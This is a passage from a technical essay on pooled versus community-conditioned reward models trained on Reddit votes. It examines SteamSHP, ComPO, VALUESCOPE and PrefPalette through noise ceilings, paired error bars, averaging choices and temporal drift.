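Accuracy may also differ between communities simply because their test pairs have different score ratios. Stanford trained SteamSHP on pairs with a ratio of at least 2 but also tested it on closer pairs, which are harder to predict. Suppose that in every community a model gets 62% of pairs right when the ratio is below 2 and 82% when it is 2 or higher. Its accuracy will be 68% in a community where 70% of the test pairs are close, and 76% in one where 30% are close. This 8-point gap comes entirely from the mix of pairs, since the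 model predicts each kind of pair equally well in both communities.

For this reason Stanford recommends reporting a curve of accuracy against score ratio instead of a single figure. If two communities' curves coincide, their averages differ because their mixes of ratios differ. If one curve is lower at every ratio, something else is wrong. Gerard and Volkova found that the accuracy of their method, which uses no preference labels, rose significantly with the score ratio in five of seven subreddits.

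### The noise ceiling

Votes are partly random, so even a perfect model would get some pairs wrong. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach. If a community's labels favour answer 1 with probability p, the best possible guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the ceiling is the average of that larger value over all the pairs. In the invented example of communities A and B, the pooled model scored 76% on B, 12 points below B's ceiling of 88%. If B's votes had been noisy enough to lower its ceiling to 76%, no model could have scored higher than the pooled model did.

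Accuracy ceilings can be surprisingly low. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula contradicted the true ranking. A model that knew the true ranking would agree with only 66.4% of these labels, about the same as SteamSHP-Large's 66.6% on r/AskBaking. The ceiling on r/AskBaking may not be that low, but a score of 66.6% alone can't distinguish a bad model from an excellent one. Newer models don't clearly score above SteamSHP's range. *KARMA* (2026), a later reward model for Reddit, has a reported score of 70.8% on comments from a wide range of subreddits, though on a different classification task.

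Estimating a ceiling normally requires several people to judge the same pair. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated images. The panels split 3–2 on 46.6% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 5–0 on 17.3%. A designer chosen at random sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model that got every 4–1 and 5–0 pair right and guessed on the 3–2 pairs would score 76.7%. The study offers both numbers as ceilings and treats an accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of a mistake, such as test data leaking into training. Its own model, trained on the designers' choices, reached 61.1%.

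The result depends heavily on how one calculates the ceiling. The 74.1% figure includes each designer's own vote in the majority that the designer is scored against. Comparing each designer with the other four instead, and counting a tie as half right, lowers the ceiling to about 60%. *TASTE*'s model would then be at the ceiling instead of 13 points below it.

A related problem arises when the same judgements are used both to estimate the ceiling and to grade the model, because the ceiling is then fitted to the noise in those judgements. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one group's labels and grading the model on the other's. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the method treats this as a warning that the ceiling may be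 too low or that test labels may have leaked, not as superhuman performance.

A ceiling also applies only to the people whose labels were used to calculate it. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs, counting "tie" as a label. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Collecting more labels from one group would not remove that kind of error for the other. Both groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the six chatbots, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

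Some of what looks like noise may be consistent disagreement between groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated judgements and found that people often fell into clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around a shared view. If r/ChangeMyView had a low accuracy ceiling because of two such camps and not careless voting, splitting the community into smaller groups would help.

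SHP has no repeated judgements, but its vote totals allow a rough estimate of the accuracy ceiling. Suppose that upvotes arrive independently, that nobody downvotes, and that each comment's observed total is its true average. If the same thread were run again, two comments with scores of 4 and 2 would swap places about 9% of the time and tie another 13%. Comments with scores of 400 and 200 would almost never swap. Repeating this calculation for every test pair would give a ceiling for each subreddit, but it would probably be too high, because the calculation treats every observed lead as the true lead and ignores herding.

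An accuracy ceiling is useful even if it is too high, because it limits how much accuracy pooling can have lost. If the pooled model scores 74% in a community and the ceiling is 77%, a model tailored to that community can score at most 3 points higher.

### A test that isolates the cost of pooling

The accuracy a community loses from pooling is the accuracy of the best model adapted to that community minus the pooled model's accuracy on the same pairs. There are two main ways to adapt a model. A conditioned model trains on everyone's pairs but also receives the community's name or a description of it. A community-specific model trains, or at least finishes its training, on that community's pairs alone. SteamSHP's breakdown gives only the pooled model's accuracy, so we can't use it to calculate how much accuracy any subreddit loses.

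Pooled and conditioned models are easy to compare fairly. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs, so that only the community label differs. A community-specific model also trains on less data. r/AskCarGuys has 3,227 training pairs, while the whole dataset has 348,718. If the subreddit's own model scores lower than the pooled model, its members may have ordinary tastes, or 3,227 pairs may be too few.

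Training another pooled model on 3,227 pairs drawn from all the subreddits would help to separate these explanations. If the model trained on the subreddit's own pairs beats this one but loses to the model trained on the full pool, the subreddit's pairs contain something useful that the others lack, but not enough to make up for the smaller dataset. The advantage may still come from knowledge of the topic rather than a difference in taste. Stanford warns that a model trained on r/AskCulinary will do poorly on r/AskCarGuys, but that could easily be because it has learned nothing about cars. Comparing subreddits with overlapping topics, such as r/AskCulinary and r/AskBaking, would better isolate differences in taste.

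The models' training pairs also need to be filtered the same way. If one model trains only on pairs with a ratio above 2 and another trains on everything, the comparison measures the effect of the filter as well as the effect of pooling. The developer should also use separate validation pairs to choose among community-aware models. Picking the one that does best on the test pairs will exaggerate how much accuracy pooling loses, because part of that model's lead will be luck.

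*The Language of Approval* (2025) shows why the test pairs must match. It predicted which Reddit posts would score in the top quarter of their subreddit, first with one model for 100 subreddits and then with a separate model for each. The pooled model had an AUC of 0.654, and the separate models averaged 0.726. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful post above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The pooled model's AUC includes comparisons between posts from different subreddits and the separate models' average does not, so the difference of 0.072 does not measure how much pooling lowers performance.

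The study also compared the models on each subreddit's own test set, which is the right comparison. With a separate model, accuracy rose by 0.10 to 0.23 on the ten subreddits that gained most and fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on the ten that lost most. The latter included several forums for memes and pictures, where the text carries less of the signal and, the researchers suggest, the pooled model benefits from its larger training set. These are extremes picked out of 100 results, so chance has probably exaggerated them, and the separate models had less data. Still, losses of that size are a good reason not to assume that pooling lowers accuracy in every community. Accuracy also varied widely among the separate models, with some reaching 0.91, so communities can differ greatly in accuracy even without pooling.

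Because the models are scored on the same pairs, the margin of error should be calculated from their differences on each pair. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models. Each pair gets a value of 1 if only the conditioned model gets it right, −1 if only the pooled model does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Pairs that both models get right or both get wrong add almost nothing to the standard error.

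On r/AskBaking, treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of about 3.3 points for the difference. If exactly one of the models is right on 12% of the pairs, the paired margin is 1.7 points. The same method could show whether the larger SteamSHP model is worse on r/AskSocialScience, where it scores 9.2 points lower. If exactly one model was right on 30 of the 130 pairs, the margin is 8.1 points, which is smaller than the drop. At 40 pairs, the margin is 9.4 points and the drop could be chance. The model cards don't give results for individual pairs, so readers can't tell which it was.

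Even a paired test needs about 2,350 test pairs from a community to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point drop in accuracy from pooling, under the same 12% assumption, and more if several pairs share a post. Only r/AskEngineers and r/AskCulinary have that many in SHP. For small subreddits, the developer can rotate the held-out portion, retraining each time, so that every pair serves as a test pair. With 18 subreddits, about one will show a significant difference at the 95% level even if pooling has no effect anywhere. *evalci* includes standard corrections for such multiple comparisons.

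### Which average to report

The 72.0% for SteamSHP-Large counts every pair equally, so r/AskEngineers has about 14 times the influence of r/AskSocialScience. The model card labels the figure "unweighted", but the plain average of its 19 rows is 73.7%. Statisticians call the average over pairs a micro average, and it measures how often the model is right on a typical pair. A macro average gives each community equal weight, so it measures how well the model does in a typical community.

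The larger SteamSHP model improves on the smaller one by 0.75 points when accuracy is averaged over pairs, but by only 0.2 when it is averaged over communities. The gain shrinks because the second method, a macro average, gives r/AskSocialScience, where the larger model lost 12 pairs, as much weight as r/AskEngineers. A macro average ensures that small communities affect the total, but it also makes the total more sensitive to their sampling error.

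Neither average shows whether a model does badly on one community and well on the rest. In the example of A and B, the micro average was 85.8% and the macro average 83%, but accuracy on B was 76%. Reporting the lowest accuracy for any community would show this. With many small communities, though, the lowest score will often come from an unlucky test set, and a community with noisy votes may come last under every model. The largest loss of accuracy from pooling is a better guide to where a separate or conditioned model would help, provided that each community's estimated loss is reported with its margin of error.

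r/AskBaking has the lowest score with both SteamSHP models, and that score is based on plenty of data. This matters to people who use SteamSHP as a judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SteamSHP-Large to measure answer quality on four subreddits, including r/AskBaking and r/AskPhilosophy, the two where that model agrees with voters least often.

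## Telling a shared model which community is asking

A pooled model gets every contested pair wrong for one of the two communities because its input doesn't identify the community. The easiest remedy is to add the subreddit's name to the input and still train one model for everyone. Kumar and colleagues tested this with ComPO (community preference optimisation), presented at the NAACL conference in 2025. They took the idea from recommender systems, which predict what a particular user will like instead of what users like on average.

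An ordinary reward model computes a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and an answer y. The conditioned version computes r(c, x, y), where c is the subreddit's name, written as plain text in front of the prompt. The loss stays the same, but the ranking of two answers can now depend on the subreddit, so one model can score the sourced essay higher for r/AskHistorians and the two-line reply higher for r/History.

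### A dataset chosen for disagreement

To test this, Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed from an April 2023 Reddit archive. They picked 187 subreddits by hand and sorted them into five subject groups, each with its own likely source of disagreement. The 71 science subreddits differ mainly in specialism, and the 11 finance subreddits in their members' incomes and goals (r/PovertyFinance, r/FinancialIndependence). The 63 politics subreddits cover parties, countries, issues and individual politicians. Another 37 cover gender and sexuality, and the remaining five, including r/AskHistorians and r/History, cover history.

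The training set has 1,371,271 pairs. Over half come from the gender group and only 2% from history.

The pairs follow SHP's timing rule, with a score ratio of at least 2 and at most five pairs per thread. Kumar and colleagues kept only English posts that a classifier recognised as questions, and only direct replies to those posts. They removed images, links, adult content, pinned items, edited or deleted text, and comments by the person who asked.

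They also dropped any pair in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. This makes it harder for a model to do well just by measuring length, but it also removes the comparisons on which the two history forums probably differ most, such as a twenty-sentence essay against a two-sentence reply.

### What the name adds to accuracy

For each subject group, the researchers compared a reward model that received the subreddit's name with one that didn't. Both started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained on the same pairs, so the name is the only difference. The last column below is the 95% margin of error for the gain, assuming that exactly one of the two models is right on 12% of the pairs, as in the earlier r/AskBaking calculation.

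| Subject group | Test pairs | Without name | With name | Gain (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.1 | ±1.0 |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 1.1 | ±2.5 |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 0.3 | ±0.9 |
| Gender | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 1.2 | ±0.5 |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 0.8 | ±0.8 |

Only the gender result is clearly more than chance. The history gain looks almost as large, but it amounts to about eight pairs, and only 492 of the 714 history pairs come from r/AskHistorians and r/History. The politics result is borderline, and accounting for pairs that share a thread would widen its margin of error further. The community name adds about 0.8 points over all 35,825 test pairs, well outside the margin of error for a sample that size, so the effect is probably real but small.

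Kumar and colleagues add that the name helped in most individual subreddits, even in groups where the average barely changed, but the individual results are too noisy to rely on. r/Conservative has 85 test pairs, so one pair is worth 1.2 points and the margin is about 7. In the science group, 63 of the 71 subreddits have fewer than 100 test pairs, and r/genetics and r/AskAstronomy have one each.

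Each pool covers one subject group, so the model without names never had to fit dentistry and socialism forums at once, and r/AskHistorians shared influence over the model with four other history forums instead of 186 assorted ones. The experiment doesn't show whether pooling all the communities would lose more. It might, since the gender group would supply half of the data, but the loss might also be no greater, because posts about dentistry are easy to tell from posts about socialism.

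The gain is also a minimum estimate of how much accuracy is lost by pooling within a group, because a better way of using the subreddit's identity could raise accuracy further.

### Answers written for a named community

The reward models were only a preliminary check. ComPO is a policy, which Kumar and colleagues trained in two stages. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate preferred comments, then tuned it on the preference pairs with DPO. At both stages, they put the subreddit's name in front of the prompt. The main baseline went through the same two stages without the names.

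For each held-out question, GPT-4 received the subreddit's name and two answers in random order, and predicted which answer would get more upvotes there. A model's win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4 chose that model's answer.

| Subject group | ComPO's win rate against DPO without names | Win rate of ComPO with a random name against ComPO with the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
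| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender | 55.0% | 46.1% |

One r/Conservative user asked for news sources that were accurate about 90% of the time. The baseline recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, among others, while ComPO suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three human annotators thought ComPO's answer would be more popular in that subreddit. They were surely right, but they weren't judging the accuracy of the news sources.

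The right-hand column comes from a test that gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit from the same subject group. The answers got worse in every group, most of all in politics, so the policy does respond to the name. But the test doesn't show that the right name works better than no name. Labelling a dentistry question r/tarantulas may make the answer worse simply because the label doesn't fit the question, even if the two communities prefer the same kinds of answers. The politics result is more persuasive because the wrong political subreddit often has different values.

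The study's other win rates suggest a smaller lead for ComPO over DPO. Kumar and colleagues also compared both policies with a model that was given subreddit names but trained only to imitate preferred comments, without preference tuning. Both policies beat this model 56–65% of the time, and their win rates differed by at most 0.6 percentage points in any group. Against a similar model without subreddit names, ComPO's win rate was 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than DPO's. If GPT-4's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, these results would imply that ComPO beats DPO in 49–52% of direct comparisons, not 55–62%.

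GPT-4's choices may not be consistent in this way. It might pick the better-written answer when one is plainly worse, and favor the one that fits the community only when both are decent. The direct win rates would then be real, but they would measure something close to a tie-breaker. For the two models trained only to imitate comments, adding the community's name made almost no difference in finance, science or politics.

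Adding the subreddit's name only when the model answers is not enough either. In early trials, Kumar and colleagues added it to the prompts of baselines trained without it. The answers didn't improve, and for some subreddits they became disfluent.

GPT-4 may also reward a caricature of each subreddit, and *RedditPersona* offers some reason to worry about this. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained shared models to write replies for a community named in the prompt, and compared five ways of dividing Reddit users into communities. Dividing them by subreddit produced the replies that a classifier could most easily match to their community. These replies were also the least like real Reddit comments on MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other.

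### What the human judges predicted

Kumar and colleagues also recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to compare ComPO's answers with the DPO baseline's. The examples came from eight subreddits, drawn from every group except science, where judging the answers would have taken specialist knowledge. Three people judged each of the 239 examples. They favoured ComPO in 46.5% of the 717 judgements and the baseline in 37.1%, and called the rest ties.

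Like GPT-4, these annotators predicted which answer would get more upvotes, rather than saying which they preferred. Nobody posted the answers to Reddit to check the predictions. The researchers matched annotators to subreddits where they could, recruiting women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. But only 13% of annotators used the subreddit daily, and 42% were new to it. The newcomers spent a few minutes reading posts and looking at vote counts before they started.

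Agreement among annotators was modest, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.36, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure somewhat overstates agreement, because when agreement was very low, the researchers added annotators and then kept the three who agreed most. The majority view matched GPT-4's choice on 69.8% of examples.

Three judgements of the same example are not independent. If they correlate at about 0.36, the margin of error on ComPO's 9.4-point lead is about 9 points, only slightly smaller than the lead itself. Some of the lead may also be unrelated to communities, since at least one annotator marked 14.2% of ComPO's answers as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% of the baseline's.

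r/Conservative showed one of the clearest preferences for ComPO, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but on 29 examples the margin is about as large as the difference. The history results were mixed, although history was where GPT-4 had favoured ComPO most strongly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the history dataset or the model may have been too small. It is also possible that GPT-4 was wrong about what history forums reward.

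### When the post already reveals the community

Kumar and colleagues think the post often makes the community's name redundant, which would explain why the name adds less than a point of accuracy even if the communities really differ. Someone who asks about a pension in pounds is probably writing in r/UKPersonalFinance, and a reward model can use that clue without the label. Its input also includes the comments, whose style and jargon are further clues.

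They trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post alone, choosing among the subreddits in the same group. Adding up its results by subreddit, it was right on about 85% of finance posts, 78% of gender posts, 76% of history posts, 75% of science posts and 67% of politics posts. It placed all 96 r/dentistry posts correctly but only 13 of 64 from r/Conservative. It recognised 84% of r/History's posts and 57% of r/AskHistorians'. (The study's appendix lists these shares as precision, but the counts show that they are recall, the proportion of a subreddit's posts that the classifier found.)

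Clues this good could hide a large disagreement. In the invented example of communities A and B, pooling lowered overall accuracy by 3.6 points. If three quarters of posts revealed their community and the pooled model used the clues perfectly, the loss would fall to 0.9 points, close to the gain from adding the community's name in ComPRed. The match is a coincidence, but an average gain below one point is still compatible with the smaller community losing 12 points on posts without clues.

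The study's direct evidence for this explanation is a regression on ComPO's written answers. GPT-4 preferred ComPO's answer to a baseline's less often when the post made its community more obvious, as measured by the log probability the classifier gave the true subreddit (coefficient −0.0234, p = 0.004).

The effect is in the predicted direction but tiny. Suppose ComPO wins 55% of the time when the classifier assigns the right subreddit a 99% probability. The coefficient then implies a win rate of about 57.6% when that probability is only 1%. If redundancy were the main limit on ComPO, one would expect a bigger difference.

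The name also doesn't consistently help more in subject groups whose posts are harder to place. Science posts are slightly harder to place than gender posts, yet the name added 0.1 points in science and 1.2 in gender. Many of the classifier's mistakes in science may be harmless. It correctly identified only 2 of 22 r/electronics posts, but confusing that forum with r/AskElectronics doesn't matter if both communities prefer the same kind of answer.

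### Noise, model size and uninformative names

Noisy votes would also shrink the gain. In *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018), about 50 people judged each of 400 pairs of Reddit images without seeing the scores. The majority chose the higher-scoring image only 68% of the time, but nearly 90% of the time when one image was among its subreddit's highest-scoring and the other had a low score. Comment scores have their own distortions. In *Talking to the crowd* (2015), a model that used only timing and position in the discussion picked the top comment 21–32% of the time, compared with little more than 10% for guessing. Adding the comments' text didn't help on r/AskMen, one of the largest subreddits in ComPRed.

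There is a limit to how much noise can hide. If random errors flip a share e of the test labels, a model whose true accuracy is a will score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e),

so the gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. ComPRed's conditioned models score about 65% overall, which is impossible if more than about 35% of labels are flipped. The factor is therefore at least 0.3, and the true gain behind the observed 0.8 points is at most about 3 points. (This assumes that flips are equally common on all pairs. Noise in the training labels could also make a community's taste harder to learn in the first place.)

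If noise is the problem, naming the community should help more on pairs with a large score ratio. Kumar and colleagues don't break their results down by score ratio. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are better at recognising well-received Reddit comments when the comments' scores are more extreme, but it didn't test whether naming the community also helps more in those cases.

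*VASTU* provides a check on the redundancy explanation. Its models had to tell comments in the top 5% of their subreddit from those below the 70th percentile, and in one condition they received only the comment. The community's name should help more when the post is hidden, but adding the subreddit's name and description raised the AUC of two fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models by only 0.01, to 0.66 and 0.65. Adding the parent comment as well raised them to 0.71 and 0.70. This doesn't rule out redundancy, because the comment's own style may have revealed the community. It is also unclear whether each model was trained on one community or several, and the name carries no information for a model trained on only one.

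A 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn the preferences of 63 political communities from pooled data. If so, telling the model which community is asking should help more as the model gets larger. But a larger model would also be better at inferring the community from the post, which would make telling it less useful. Even a well-controlled experiment on model size could therefore be hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues did not run one, citing their computing budget.

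Perhaps the name is a poor description. A newcomer could learn almost nothing from "r/oney" about what its members upvote. But a label can be useful without meaning anything. In *UserIdentifier*, Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, with a fixed string in front of each user's tweets. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.1% whether the strings were real usernames or random. Among users who were nearly always positive or nearly always negative, random strings raised it from 86.3% to 90.4%.

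The model learned what each string meant from about 50 tweets per user, far fewer than the 2,937 training pairs for r/Conservative, although learning that someone is usually cheerful is easier than learning what a forum upvotes. Still, an uninformative name is a better explanation for r/TransSupport, with 53 training pairs, than for the large subreddits that dominate the averages. If that explanation is right, a fuller description should help most where data are scarce, and *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) did find that richer community profiles worked better than basic subreddit information.

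The gain may be small mainly because of the test pairs. Both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so their writers usually had the same audience in mind. A question on r/Conservative seldom attracts one serious answer recommending the *Guardian* and another recommending Fox News, and if it does, the first may be removed before it can enter the dataset. The reward model therefore mostly had to choose between two answers that both suited the forum, and r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal might well agree on which is better. A policy can write either the *Guardian* answer or the Fox News one, and the community's name may then determine which of them the reward model scores higher.

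## Training a separate model for each community

Even when the input includes the subreddit's name, all communities share one set of weights, so a large subreddit's preference pairs can affect a small subreddit's scores. Training a separate model for each community removes that influence, but each model has less training data because it learns only from that community's votes.

### Thirteen subreddits, thirteen predictors

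Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, built a separate vote predictor for each of 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. They started with copies of DialogRPT, a model based on GPT-2 and trained on 133 million examples from across Reddit, then trained each copy further on one subreddit's comments. Even the smallest set, from r/asksciencediscussion, had 141,000 comments, and the largest, from r/wallstreetbets, had 49.3 million.

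The predictor estimates the logarithm of a comment's net votes. To measure pairwise accuracy, the researchers drew random pairs of comments and checked whether the one with more votes also had the higher estimate. Accuracy averaged 73.9% across the 13 subreddits, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, and ranged from 67.3% for r/libertarian to 80.8% for r/askwomen.

Much of this accuracy comes from knowing when people posted.

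| What the predictor receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comment | 61.7% |
| Comment and post title | 66.1% |
| Comment, post title and time | 73.9% |
| Comment, post title, time and author | 73.5% |

The time of posting adds almost 8 points by revealing the head starts that SHP's timing rule is meant to remove. *KARMA* notes that earlier work on a single subreddit also found timestamps highly influential. A timestamp is no use to a developer scoring a chatbot's answers, so 66.1% is the more relevant figure. Kumar and colleagues' shared models, which received the subreddit's name, averaged about 65% on ComPRed, but the two sets of test pairs are too different for a fair comparison. Park and colleagues' results show that separate predictors work, but they did not train a pooled model on their own data, so it is unclear whether 13 predictors work better than one.

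### Reading norms from a predictor

A separate predictor can also help describe what its community rewards. Park and colleagues borrowed a method from the social scientist Jay Jackson, who in 1966 plotted a group's approval against the amount of some behaviour. For formality, the horizontal axis runs from very casual to very formal, and the vertical axis shows the predicted number of votes.

To measure formality, GPT-4 compared pairs of comments and picked the more formal one, and a small classifier learned from 1,250 of these judgements for each subject group. A comment's formality is the share of other comments that are judged less formal. Llama 3 8B then rewrote real comments in five versions, from very casual to very formal, with instructions to keep the meaning. Filters, including ones for fluency and meaning, removed a third of the rewrites.

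Finally, the subreddit's predictor scored each original and its rewrite, using the same post title and timestamp for both. In the paper's illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Since the topic and timing stay the same, the researchers attribute the 3 extra points to formality.

In the three politics subreddits, predicted approval barely changes between neutral and formal comments but falls steeply as comments become more casual. r/askscience favours supportive comments much more than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, does. r/democrats and r/republican have similar approval curves for several norms, including humour and sarcasm, while r/libertarian differs from both. Two forums can therefore oppose each other on policy and still reward the same writing style, which a pooled model could learn from both. The curves don't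 cover what a comment argues, and Democrats and Republicans would probably disagree about that.

These curves depend on how a predictor trained on human comments scores machine rewrites. Annotators judged that 86% of the rewrites had at least roughly the same meaning as the originals. But in politics, they thought only 13% of the rewrites were written by humans, compared with 73% of the real comments. Some of the apparent dislike of casual political comments may be due to Llama's unconvincing slang.

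### PrefPalette's 19 attributes

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) builds 19 attributes into the preference model itself. Nine describe how something is written, such as its verbosity, sarcasm or empathy. The other ten are basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and hedonism.

For each attribute, the researchers first took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had Llama 3 405B rewrite each comment at five levels of that attribute. One comment begins "are u kidding me" at the lowest level of supportiveness and includes "so glad you brought this up" at the highest. The five versions are meant to differ only in the attribute, so any two form a training pair in which it is already known which one shows more of it. Each comment yields ten pairs, or 680,000 pairs per attribute in total, without any human labelling.

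A language model with 1 billion parameters then learned each attribute from its pairs, using the same loss as a reward model. These attribute predictors chose correctly between held-out rewrites at least 98% of the time. The test is lenient because the large Llama model wrote both the training and the test examples. The small models learned to recognize sarcasm as that model writes it, which may differ from sarcasm on r/MaliciousCompliance.

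The preference model, also with 1 billion parameters, turns a post and comment into a list of numbers, h₀, that represents the text. Each attribute predictor produces a similar list, hᵢ. The model combines them as

h = h₀ + γ Σ αᵢhᵢ,

and a final layer converts h into a score. The attention weights αᵢ are positive and sum to 1, and the model calculates them afresh for each comment. The number γ, which the model learns, sets how much the attributes count overall. During training, the researchers switched the attribute term off more and more often, up to 80% of the time, so that the finished model can score comments without running the 19 predictors.

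A subreddit's profile is the average of the attention weights over its pairs. The following profiles fit what the forums are for. Verbosity and stimulation have the largest weights in r/AskHistorians, while verbosity has less influence in r/NoStupidQuestions than in any other subreddit. Sarcasm and directness have the largest weights in both r/MaliciousCompliance and r/RoastMe. Supportiveness has its greatest influence in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum.

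A large weight shows that the model uses an attribute, but not whether the community likes or dislikes it, so Li and colleagues also checked whether attributes correlated positively or negatively with preference. Comment length correlated with preference at 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. Annotators also rated 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments for each of three other attributes, and the correlations were 0.10 for stimulation, −0.04 for security and −0.06 for power. This order matches the prediction, but with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 0.2, so the true correlations could all be zero.

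### What PrefPalette's accuracy measures

Li and colleagues trained the models on comments from 2022. They tested them on 45 of the subreddits, once on held-out posts from the same year and once on comments from January 2023.

| Model | 2022 | January 2023 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given instructions but no training | 57.9% | – | – |
| Standard reward model | 80.9% | 56.2% | 24.7 |
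| "ValueScope" | 83.7% | 68.0% | 15.7 |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% | 15.6 |

The paper's headline claim is that PrefPalette outperforms GPT-4o by 46.6% in relative terms. PrefPalette scores 84.9 and GPT-4o scores 57.9, a difference of 27 points. A standard reward model trained on Reddit votes already beats GPT-4o by 23 points, so most of the gain comes from training on those votes.

The row called "ValueScope" is the standard reward model with timestamps added, not Park and colleagues' set of 13 predictors. The rise from 80.9% to 83.7% therefore comes from the timestamps, not from training a separate model for each community. PrefPalette without its attributes also averages 83.7%, so the attributes add 1.2 points.

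PrefPalette may not be a set of separate models either. Li and colleagues describe the attribute predictors as "universal" but never state whether they trained one preference model or 45. The appendix lists 100,000 training steps of 128 pairs each, or 12.8 million pairs in total. With up to 100,000 pairs per subreddit, 6% of posts held out and three passes through the data, 45 subreddits would supply up to 12.7 million. A single subreddit would run out after about 2,200 steps. (Elsewhere the appendix gives 10,000 pairs per subreddit, but 100,000 steps would then amount to about two passes through all 680 subreddits, which also points to joint training.)

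PrefPalette was therefore much more likely trained on all the communities jointly than on each one separately. If so, it is a pooled model that infers what each community values from the text, since the paper describes its input as a post and a comment without the subreddit's name.

Accuracy still varies widely, from 69.4% on r/NoStupidQuestions to 91.8% on r/confession among the subreddits with published results. The standard reward model ranges from 63.2% to 89.9%, so modelling the attributes narrows the gap only a little. Some of the variation probably reflects how noisy each forum's votes are, and some may come from conventions that are easy to detect, as in r/AskOuija (90.6%), where members spell out answers one letter at a time.

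### Does a month cost more than pooling?

PrefPalette's 15.6-point drop is far larger than any average loss from pooling in the experiments so far. In ComPRed, for example, leaving out the subreddit's name lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. If communities' tastes really changed that fast, collecting fresh votes would matter more than separating communities.

But January 2023 directly follows the training period, and other evidence suggests tastes move more slowly. *The Language of Approval* estimated how features of a post's language affect its chance of a high score in 100 subreddits, first for May to July 2020 and then for July to September. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76. Some of the difference between them is estimation error, so the underlying preferences were probably steadier than this correlation suggests.

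Park and colleagues found changes over the longer period from 2019 to 2023. Predicted approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply in both r/democrats and r/republican around the 2020 US election, then declined. In 2021, members unhappy with the culture of r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew, which became more supportive and less humorous, while the original forum moved the other way. Norms changed most where members felt strongly but agreed less with one another, although these two measures explained only 9% to 28% of the variation in change. Because these shifts occurred over half-years and around unusual events, they make a collapse within a month look less plausible.

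The 2022 test was probably too easy. The standard reward model scored 89.0% on r/AskHistorians, while SteamSHP-Large, which is nearly as big, scored 74.8% on SHP's pairs from the same forum. Li and colleagues don't describe a minimum score or a timing rule like SHP's, so their pairs may match a popular early comment with one that readers voted down. The held-out posts were also drawn at random from 2022, so they share that year's news, running jokes and regular contributors with the training posts.

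The January labels may also be worse. Li and colleagues say they collected their Reddit data that same month, so people may still have been voting on some comments. This noise can't explain the whole drop, because random errors would have to flip 40% of the labels to lower the standard model's accuracy from 80.9% to 56.2%. Timestamps added only 2.8 points on the 2022 pairs but 11.8 points on the January pairs, so exposure seems to have decided many more of the January labels. That would be a change in the data rather than in what people like.

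A proper measure of drift would compare the 2022 model with a second model, trained on January's comments, on the same held-out January pairs. The difference would show how much worse a model does when trained on old data. Without that comparison, the 15.6 points are best treated as a reason for caution about test sets from the same period as the training data.

Even slow changes in a community's preferences are harder to track with a separate model than with a pooled one. SHP's 3,041 pairs from r/AskSocialScience come from a search that began with the forum's top posts of all time. A separate model trained only on the past year's votes would have far fewer pairs, whereas a pooled model could still learn general changes from busier forums.

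### Moving a model to another subreddit

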